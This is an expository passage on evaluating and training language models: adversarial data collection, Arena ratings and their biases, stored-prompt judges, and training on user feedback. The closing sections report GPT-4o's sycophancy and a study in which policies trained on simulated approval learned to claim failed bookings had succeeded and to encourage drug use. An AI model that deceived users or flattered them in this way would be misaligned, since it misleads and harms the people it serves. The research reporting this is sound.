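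The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had misled BERT. For each passage, the second contained the same number of questions as the first, chosen at random from everything the BERT group had written, and the third contained the same number from the ordinary group. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa, which neither group had worked with, answered exactly right after training on each set.

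| Training questions | Tested on questions that misled BERT | Tested on a random sample from the BERT group | Tested on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that misled BERT | **49.2** | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| Random sample from the BERT group | 48.0 | **70.3** | 72.5 |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9 | 67.0 | **74.4** |

In every column, the model trained on questions from the same source as the test scores best. Training on misleading questions rather than ordinary ones raises the score on misleading questions by 6.3 points and lowers it on ordinary questions by 6.5 points, so which kind seems to make better training data depends on which kind a researcher tests on.

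Wallace and colleagues also tested on a pool of held-out sentences from all three groups and found the same order as on the expert set. Pooling doesn't fully remove the problem, because two of the three groups had written against a model. The expert set is fairer, but it may also slightly favor data written against a model, because its writers aimed for challenging examples, which may resemble such data more than ordinary sentences do. The researchers who wrote most of the set also expected the updated model's data to do best. Separate scores on the 320 examples from the other five experts would show whether their expectation affected the result.

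### Why one round gave a different answer

Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on other researchers' data. Training on misleading questions usually improved results on three sets of questions that people had written to mislead models. RoBERTa scored 21.9, 30.2 and 46.3 on these sets after training on the questions that misled BERT, and 12.8, 20.0 and 40.0 after training on ordinary questions.

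Models trained on ordinary questions usually did better on 12 other question-answering datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions written against BERT, and the gap was more than 10 points on six of those nine. RoBERTa did much better on the DROP dataset when trained on the adversarial questions, but the people who wrote DROP had also been trying to mislead a model.

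The writers' choices help explain these results. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 questions that misled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus turned to other kinds of question. Training only on their successes leaves out much of what people normally ask. Models trained on a random sample of the same writers' questions usually did better than models trained only on the successful ones, so developers have reason to keep the failed attempts too.

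The two studies' short-run results agree, since ordinary data also led in Wallace and colleagues' first rounds. Updating the model can't be the whole reason for the later reversal, because examples written against an unchanging model also overtook ordinary data. Another possible reason is the number of examples per passage, which was about three questions in Kaushik and colleagues' training set and about 700 sentences in Wallace and colleagues'. With so many ordinary sentences about the same passage, new ones may repeat earlier ones, while writers who must mislead a model have to look for something new.

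The success of the 20 rounds is also narrow, because the experts' examples concerned the same ten passages as the training data. When Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on two outside inference datasets, all three groups' models did about as well as the starting model. So the experiment shows that writing examples against a changing model can improve a model's understanding of a fixed set of texts, but not that the improvement carries over to new texts.

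### Tests built from a model's mistakes

Developers can use the same method to build harder tests. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for natural language inference because models were quickly reaching human-level scores on existing tests. Each writer received a passage and one of three labels, then wrote sentences that fit the label until the model mislabeled one or the writer ran out of attempts (five in the first round, ten in later rounds). Two other people checked each sentence that misled the model, and a third settled any disagreement.

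The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model after each. The training set included sentences the model had answered correctly, but the test set contained only confirmed mistakes. Writers found the job harder as the models improved. Confirmed mistakes fell from 18% of attempts in the first round to 8% in the second, and the average time to produce one rose from about 3.3 minutes to 5.9.

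In the third round, the rate of mistakes rose slightly to 8.6%, but the researchers had also added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%. How often people can mislead a model is therefore a useful measure of progress only if the passages and the writers' skill stay the same.

Some writers contributed only to the test set, which let the researchers check whether models learned the habits of particular writers. Before training on any of the new data, RoBERTa scored about the same on these writers' examples (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on their examples and 53.7% on the whole set. These writers' examples were not harder to begin with, so some of the improvement probably came from learning how the other writers wrote.

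Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this way of working into a public website, where people could write examples against current models and have others check them. It began with four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
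| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Models and instructions differed between tasks, so the last column doesn't show which tasks were harder. For hate speech, the organizers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers, and they retrained the model after each round. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, which is better evidence of progress than a lower rate of mistakes on the analysts' examples.

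Kiela and colleagues expected that writers would increasingly need expertise in how models fail. Their platform suited tasks with a definite right answer better than open-ended text generation, where mistakes are harder to identify. They suggested, among other things, asking the writer whether the model's answer is good enough, which is closer to public voting on chat models.

### Penalizing the model in the loop

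A test made only from one model's mistakes puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each answer 90% of ordinary examples correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made from the first model's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. The second model would score lower if the two models shared more mistakes.

Nie and colleagues' results contain a clear example. They had used BERT to collect the first round and RoBERTa to collect the second. After both models had trained on the first round's data as well as older datasets, they scored as follows:

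| Model | Older test (SNLI) | First-round test, built from BERT's mistakes | Second-round test, built from RoBERTa's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 44.2% | 32.6% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% | 68.7% | 19.3% |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on the older test and the first round, but on the second round it scored 13 points below BERT and well below the 33% expected from guessing. Neither round's test fairly measures the difference between the two models.

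In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem with 18 models. They mostly used automatic filtering, which selects hard examples from an existing test without anyone writing new ones. An algorithm trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, removes the examples that most classifiers get right, and repeats until few examples qualify for removal.

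Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for every model. On one inference dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking also depended heavily on the filter. Almost every model fell several places when the filter shared its base model, and none rose. Scores on the hardest sets were close together and near chance, so a few examples could change a model's rank.

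The remaining examples were also those on which human labelers had disagreed most. Some may have been difficult, while others were ambiguous or mislabeled. When a test counts only one label as correct, the ranking depends partly on which models' answers match that label on examples where people disagreed.

There is less evidence about examples written by people. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, where most other models scored near chance. But only two of the models they studied had been used to collect such datasets, so they drew no firm conclusion. Stronger models still tended to do better on these datasets, which suggests that the examples were not hard only for the model they were written against.

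Nie and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picking one at random for each attempt. Together, the copies still scored below chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses in that class of model, not just in one copy. This only partly answers the objection, because a model of a different design may not share those weaknesses.

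Earlier in 2021, before Phang and colleagues' paper, Kiela and colleagues proposed putting models of different designs in the loop together, and they began doing so in the fourth round of the inference task. They acknowledged that this can't include models that don't exist yet. They also advised testing on all the rounds and on good fixed tests, and combining adversarial examples with natural ones. Phang and colleagues agreed that using several models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but in their experiments, filtering with any of the models selected disputed examples, so combining models would not remove those examples.

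The unfairness matters most for ranking models. A developer who only wants to find and fix one model's faults can use that model's mistakes without this problem. But comparing two models requires a test that didn't come from either of them, like the experts' examples in the 20-round experiment.

### How far repeated rounds can go

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether a model will keep improving if people keep finding its mistakes. In their simplest version, each round has these steps:

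1. Developers train a model whose error on the current data is at most ε.
2. People find the full range of cases that the model gets wrong, in proportion to how often they occur.
3. The next round's data is an equal mixture of the starting data and the mistakes of every model so far.

The final answer to each case is the majority vote of all the models. The theory assumes unlimited data and, at first, that some model could answer every case correctly. If training were perfect (ε = 0), each new model would correctly answer every case that earlier models got wrong. No two models would share a mistake, so a vote among three would always be correct.

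Real training leaves some error. Suppose ε is 1% and the starting data represent the cases of interest well. The first model is then wrong on at most 1% of cases. The second trains on a mixture in which one half is the first model's mistakes, so it can be wrong on at most 2% of either half. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 2% of that 1%, or 0.02% of all cases.

The third model trains on a mixture of three parts and can be wrong on at most 3% of each. It and the first model are both wrong on at most 0.03% of cases. It and the second are both wrong on at most 0.06%, since the second can be wrong on 2% of cases overall. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so three rounds reduce the maximum error from 1% to 0.11%. In general, the limit is proportional to ε².

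More rounds may not improve on this. Shirali and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which the vote's error can stay at or above ε²/8, however many rounds people complete and however developers weight the data and the votes. This is because each part of the mixture counts for less as more are added, so a model can do worse on any single part and still meet the overall standard. By the hundredth model, each part makes up 1% of the data, and a model could get every case in one part wrong and still have an error of only 1%.

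This is a worst case, so the researchers simulated the process to see whether it happens in practice. They used a set of images and a set of inference examples, and gave more weight to each model's mistakes instead of asking people to find them. They kept only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error still leveled off above zero in both cases, and runs that started badly tended to keep doing badly.

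The continued gains in Wallace and colleagues' experiment are consistent with the theory. In the theory, people find every kind of mistake in one round, but 550 sentences can reveal only some of them, so one round in the theory could correspond to many real rounds. Wallace and colleagues also tested a single retrained model instead of a vote, and its error was still far from zero. They stopped after 20 rounds because performance on their held-out data had begun to level off.

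Wrong or disputed labels make the problem worse. Suppose 4% of cases have random yes-or-no labels and a model is right on 99% of the others. It will get half of the random cases wrong, which is 2% of all cases, and about another 1% wrong for ordinary reasons. About two thirds of the mistakes that people find will then come from the random 4%. Adding these to the data won't help the next model avoid them, because their labels are random. Shirali and colleagues prove that such cases can come to make up a large share of the data, which is consistent with Phang and colleagues' finding of disputed labels after filtering.

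Checking labels reduces this risk but shrinks the dataset. Wallace and colleagues discarded 37% of the sentences from the updated group, compared with 30% from the ordinary group. The checks probably also removed some correctly labeled sentences that people found hard.

In theory, a more complex design can reduce the error further. Developers run three rounds and combine the resulting models into one by vote. People find the combined model's mistakes, and the developers run another three rounds on data that include those mistakes. After a third set of three rounds, the three combined models vote. The limit on the error is proportional to ε³ instead of ε². Ignoring constants, an error of 1% would fall to 0.01% with the simple design and 0.0001% with this one.

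The design needs nine rounds, and developers have to run them in order because people working on separate sets at the same time might find the same mistakes. With another layer, it would need 27 rounds, more than in any experiment Shirali and colleagues knew of. They also considered letting the model grow more complex with each new set of mistakes. This could in theory remove all error, but it would take either too many rounds or more computing than is feasible.

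## Testing chat models with live users or with stored questions

The experts' test in the 20-round experiment worked because every sentence had a correct label. Most requests to a chat assistant have no single correct reply, so developers often compare assistants by which replies people prefer. They can ask live users, who bring their own questions, or store a set of questions and have a model judge the replies. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known live test, a free public website that began collecting votes in April 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

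### From votes to ratings

A user types any prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. The user can continue the conversation or vote for one reply, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Every vote is a new human judgment of new outputs. Unlike writers who earn a bonus for misleading a model, these users get no reward for finding its mistakes.

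The site fits ratings to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, here on the scale used for chess:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes that pick a winner, and one that leads by 400 points should win 91%.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 75 of 100 against model C. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so its lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), about 70 points. B's odds against C are 3, which gives a lead of 191 points. A and C have never been compared, but A is 261 points ahead of C, so the formula predicts that A would win 82% of the votes between them.

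Users then compare A and C 100 times, and A wins only 70. No set of ratings can match all three results. The fitting procedure chooses the ratings that give each model the same expected number of wins as it actually had:

| Pair | Actual share won by the first model | Share implied by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 55% |
| B against C | 75% | 70% |
| A against C | 70% | 75% |

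B's lead over C has fallen from 191 points to 150, although no new vote involved B. So a model's rating depends on comparisons between other models as well as on its own results.

Chiang and colleagues concentrate votes on the pairs of models where more votes would reduce uncertainty most, and weight the votes to correct for the uneven sampling. In a simulation, choosing pairs at random took 54% more votes to estimate every pair's win rate with the same precision, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings.

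Models with close ratings still need many votes to separate. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the ranking, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points (margin of error 10), followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520 (margin of error 5). A 7-point lead means winning 51% of decisive votes. Confirming that directly would take about 10,000 decisive votes between the two models, but Carbon had only 4,262 votes in total. Even against the tenth-place model, which was 26 points behind, Carbon would be expected to win only 54% of decisive votes.

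### Who votes and what they ask

By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of these users to be hobbyists and researchers. LMArena (2026) later reported that the site had 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and more than 60 million conversations a month. Most conversations probably don't produce a vote, since the main text ranking had only 7.9 million votes on 394 models by 21 August 2026, according to a summary by the Iranian news agency Mehr News (*رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, 2026). Users choose whether to vote, so the voters may differ from the site's other users and from people who use chatbots elsewhere.

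Chiang and colleagues grouped the early prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions, the largest of which made up only 1% of the prompts. The mix of topics matters because the gap between two models can vary widely by topic. In tests on 30 prompts per topic, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on recommending films. These percentages correspond to rating gaps of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. The exact gaps are uncertain with so few prompts, but a ranking of the same models could change considerably if users began asking for more code.

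The mix of prompts has changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese ranking, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. Programming, mathematics and longer conversations also became more common.

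Many live prompts repeat or closely resemble earlier ones. Cohere, an AI company that employs many of the researchers on the study, received 197,217 single-turn prompts through its own models on the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates reduced each month's prompts by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's test.

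To check users' votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check and judge some of the same replies without knowing which models had written them. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Users agreed with each student on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while the students agreed with each other on 79% of comparisons in one set and 90% in the other. Most of the difference came from users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

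Such mistakes make models look more alike than they are. Users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a small Llama 2 model 81% of the time, but the two experts preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's rating lead would be about 250 points based on the users' votes and about 350 based on the experts'. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rankings like this measure how persuasive replies are to typical users. The experts' judgments suggest that votes also reflect the quality of the replies, at least when the models differ as much as these did. When two models are nearly equal, a more persuasive style could determine which one ranks higher.

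### Private versions and unequal data

Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models. They found that the operators let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

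Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above its true rating on average. In November 2026, 21 points separated first place from fifth on Arena. The advantage from luck would fade if the released model's rating used only votes cast after its release. But a developer may also find a version that is better for Arena's users, and this advantage would last.

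The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions should add more points. They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance alone could produce this 17-point difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less often.

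Developers also receive very different amounts of data from the site. OpenAI's and Google's models received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of it, while 83 models with published parameters shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt users send to it, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere may have to request the data and receives only 20%.

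To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equally large mixtures of examples. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a stored set of prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
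|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate, which was not based on live votes, rose by 112% in relative terms. This shows that training on the site's data helps with similar prompts, much as training on misleading questions helped with other misleading questions in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting because MMLU scores did not improve. However, MMLU's multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model answers open-ended requests, so some of the gain could be real progress at answering people.

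The ranking can also become distorted when the site stops showing some models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing to users, although it listed only 47 as retired. They also ran a simulation with four models in which the kind of prompt changed halfway through. Model B usually beat model D on the early prompts but usually lost to it on the later ones. When the researchers removed D at the halfway point, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so B's rating was too high and D's too low. The researchers chose to make the change in prompts large, so the simulation doesn't show how much the real ranking is off.

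LMArena disputed the study's claims, as The Decoder reported in *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome because it competes in the ranking. But the case of Llama 4 doesn't depend on the study's estimates. Meta acknowledged submitting a chatbot version optimized for the site, and the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it later.

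Singh and colleagues recommended that the operators publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. They also asked for fair sampling and a public list of retired models. The operators had committed to a consistent sampling rate in December 2024, but Singh and colleagues still saw differences after that.

By August 2026, the site published a range of possible ranks for each model and had added a measure of factual accuracy based on checking claims in the replies. These changes help with uncertain ranks and missed errors, but not with the selection of private versions. LMArena has also sold evaluations to AI developers since September 2025 and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. These sales make public rules and complete results more important, though they don't show that paying affects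 a model's rank.

### Five hundred stored prompts

Live voting is too slow for a developer who wants to compare several versions of a model in an afternoon. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from prompts that users had already written. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts. GPT-4-Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring knowledge of a field. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

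The model under test answers all 500 Arena-Hard prompts. A judge model compares each answer twice with a baseline answer from an early version of GPT-4, reversing their order the second time. The 1,000 judgments cost about $20. Developers can repeat the test whenever they like with the same prompts, judge and baseline, generating new outputs but collecting no new human judgments.

Li and colleagues compared the results with the site's English-language ranking of 13 April 2024, which was based on people's votes. Across 20 models, from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Llama 2 and Vicuna, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 93.2%. The widely quoted figure of 98.6% comes from a narrower comparison, which used only votes on hard English prompts and corrected both rankings for the length and formatting of replies.

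Even a very high rank correlation can hide serious errors among similar models. Suppose a test sorts 20 models correctly into five groups of four, but reverses the order within every group. Its rank correlation would still be 92.5%. Li and colleagues call rank correlation a coarse measure. The 2024 agreement also doesn't establish whether the test would correctly order the top ten models of November 2026, which are only 26 points apart.

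The correlation also depended heavily on the judge. It was 93.2% with GPT-4-Turbo, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. Combining GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the higher figure of 96.5%. GPT-4-Turbo also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did. Instructing Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with the correction for style, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

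Leakage is a risk because the prompts are public. A developer can train on them directly, or on similar prompts from the site, as in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

The test also becomes less useful over time, because its prompts stay the same while users' requests change, and because newer models eventually beat the baseline almost every time. If two models win 95% and 96% of their comparisons, the standard error from having only 500 prompts is about as large as the difference between them. Li and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could build a new set cheaply. Scoring 200,000 prompts costs about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo, or $45 with Llama 3 70B. But scores on a new set aren't comparable with scores on the old one unless someone tests the same models on both.

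### Comparing votes from different years

Models and prompts change during a live test, and voters' standards may change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Harder prompts did not explain the increase, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts in single-turn conversations. New voters did not fully explain it either, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, a proxy for the same person. People who arrived later were also harsher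 from their first recorded vote.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to better models raising people's standards. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to win about 78% of decisive votes against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models on the site was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Without the fixed pairs, these two shares would make it look as if the models had hardly improved.

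Choices between two replies were more stable. In 2024, the higher-rated model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, although it had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes. This is probably because voters compare the two replies with each other, not with a remembered standard. By contrast, labelers' ratings from 1 to 10 drifted in the GPT-2 project. A developer who collects labels such as "acceptable" in rounds could therefore mistake rising standards for a worse model.

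Researchers can measure the drift using models that haven't changed. Suppose 17% of votes on an assistant are "both are bad" in March, and 25% of votes on its new version are in August. If the share for unchanged models also rose by 8 points over those months, the increase is no evidence that the new version is worse. Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 models, estimating the drift for each model from pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

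A model's rank is also a poor measure of change because it depends on other models' scores. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 (High) third in mid-October with 1,504 points. Five weeks later it was eighth with 1,503, and four of the models above it had not been in October's top ten.

### The same questions with and without a person

Arena's votes show which reply people prefer, but not whether the reply helped them reach a correct answer. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured this using 396 MMLU questions with known answers on mathematics, physics and moral judgments. They gave the same questions to the models alone, to people alone, and to people who could chat with a model.

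For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants received $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Some had to try each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot, and others could use it immediately. The researchers required at least one real message per question but otherwise let people write what they liked. They also had each model answer every question alone 50 times.

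In the usual form of the test, the model sees the complete question and may reply only with a letter. Scores from this form differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the scores of people using the same model. When the model could write a normal reply, the difference was 10 points.

| Condition | Accuracy gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Model alone, normal replies | 25 points |
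| People using the model immediately | 9 points |
| People answering alone first, then using the model | 5 points |

The results with people could therefore change which of the two models a developer chooses. The smaller model costs less to run, and a developer may accept a difference of 5 to 9 points but would not accept one of 25.

The gap narrowed partly because people didn't always send the model the whole question. Only 34% of conversations followed the stored test's pattern, in which the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user accepts the answer. Other users asked a related question or left out something important, such as a number in a mathematics problem.

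The researchers then looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times, but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of the errors therefore arose in the exchange between the person and the model, rather than from people rejecting correct answers. Another GPT-4o model classified the conversations and may have misclassified some, so these percentages may be inexact.

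People also corrected the models. On questions that a model almost always got wrong alone, some people reached the correct answer when using it. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer after the person rephrased the question. In the rest, people found the answer despite the model. Such corrections were more common with Llama 3.1 8B, which made more mistakes to correct. Overall, after using a chatbot, people corrected 54% of their wrong first answers and changed 10% of their correct first answers to wrong ones.

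A simulated user could make this kind of test cheaper. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, but it made too few human mistakes and overestimated how well people would do. After they trained it on real conversations, its accuracy on new questions correlated with people's results at 0.63 when the model being tested was GPT-4o and 0.65 when it was Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, testing the model alone with normal replies did almost as well, at 0.61.

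The participants answered questions that someone else had chosen, and both models date from 2024. People may describe their own problems better or worse, and newer models may be better at noticing missing information, so the gaps could be quite different in size today. But a test that always supplies a complete question can't measure how well a model notices what is missing.

### Matching the test to the comparison

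| Test | What it measures | Comparing two models now | Comparing results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live votes | Which replies the site's users prefer on their own prompts | Reliable when the gap exceeds the margins and neither score is the best of many private attempts | Ratings, if unchanged models still collect votes; not ranks or uncorrected "both are bad" shares |
| Stored prompts with a model judge | Which replies the judge prefers on those prompts | Useful for versions of one model, if none has trained on similar prompts | Possible with the same prompts, judge and baseline, until models win nearly every comparison |
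| Stored questions with people using the model | How often people reach the correct answer | Shows how much a better model helps its users | Needs new participants and an unchanged model, because people's skill with chatbots may change |

A developer can use stored prompts to select a few promising versions cheaply, then test them with people. The final test should use new prompts, because the selected version may have scored well partly by luck or because it suited the stored ones. If the aim is to help people solve problems, the developer needs to measure whether they solve more of them, not only whether they rate the version higher.

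## Training on the reactions of a product's users

Companies can train on the reactions of people who use their chat products, such as presses of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Unlike Arena voters, these people haven't come to compare models. Their reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for. But users can approve of a reply that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the replies had become too flattering.

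### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored each reply using several reward signals, such as whether it was correct, safe and likely to please users, and weighted each signal by how much it should count.

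OpenAI's April update changed the use of feedback, the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It didn't publish the signal's weight or say whether new reactions kept arriving during training. The policy was trained on fresh outputs, but the human judgments behind the signal may have been older.

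OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored evaluations, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| Live test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who talked with the model | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) | None in the release process |

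The company had to decide whether the testers' unease outweighed the good results elsewhere. It released the update because users in the live test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

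OpenAI then announced plans to add sycophancy tests and to let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the live test had good results.

### Known facts and suspected causes

OpenAI confirmed that the update added the new signal, that the resulting model was more sycophantic and that its checks had missed this, but it was less sure of the cause. In its "early assessment", several changes may each have contributed, and it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

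OpenAI had been more definite a few days earlier, when its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, so the change in April may have been in how OpenAI used these reactions.

Neither account reports training the same update without the new signal, which would settle the question. Testing each change separately wouldn't have been enough. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 6 points, and each of three changes raises it by 2.5. With any one change, the reply still loses 3.5 points overall, but with all three it gains 1.5.

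Sycophancy can also arise without training on user reactions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on its origin. One study found sycophancy in models before any preference training, but a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this. Another found that 11 models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts, and that existing preference datasets rewarded this kind of behavior. Some of GPT-4o's sycophancy could therefore have come from training data other than user reactions.

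### Approval as both target and test

The live test used new outputs, new human judgments and the users' own prompts, but it didn't detect the problem. Suppose users approve of 70% of an assistant's comments on their business plans, and two new versions each raise approval to 73%, one by finding more real flaws and the other by praising every plan. Training on approval rewards both equally, and a live test of approval can't distinguish between them.

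Such a test can reveal over-optimization of a reward model, but it can't reveal that people approve of the wrong things, as with the labelers who both trained and tested GPT-2's summarization policies. OpenAI's live test also recorded which of two replies users chose and how they used the product, but flattery could improve those measures too. A short test ends before anyone has acted on bad advice and seen the result.

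Detecting flattery requires a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three such measures. SycEval measures how often a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one when the user objects. A second test measures how often the model agrees with opinions the user has expressed about politics, philosophy and language technology. Elephant has GPT-4o judge whether replies validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a premise that they should challenge. Developers can run all three on stored prompts before release.

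### A warning from simulated users

Stored tests can miss flattery that a model shows only to certain people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before the GPT-4o update. The main model they trained was Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct.

In each round, the policy talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users would. Both the replies and the simulated ratings were therefore new in every round. The policy then trained on the conversations rated especially good or bad. The training method, KTO, is similar to DPO but uses individual examples rated good or bad instead of pairs.

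In one setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when it encouraged them. The policy learned harmful behavior within a few rounds, even though the starting model had safety training.

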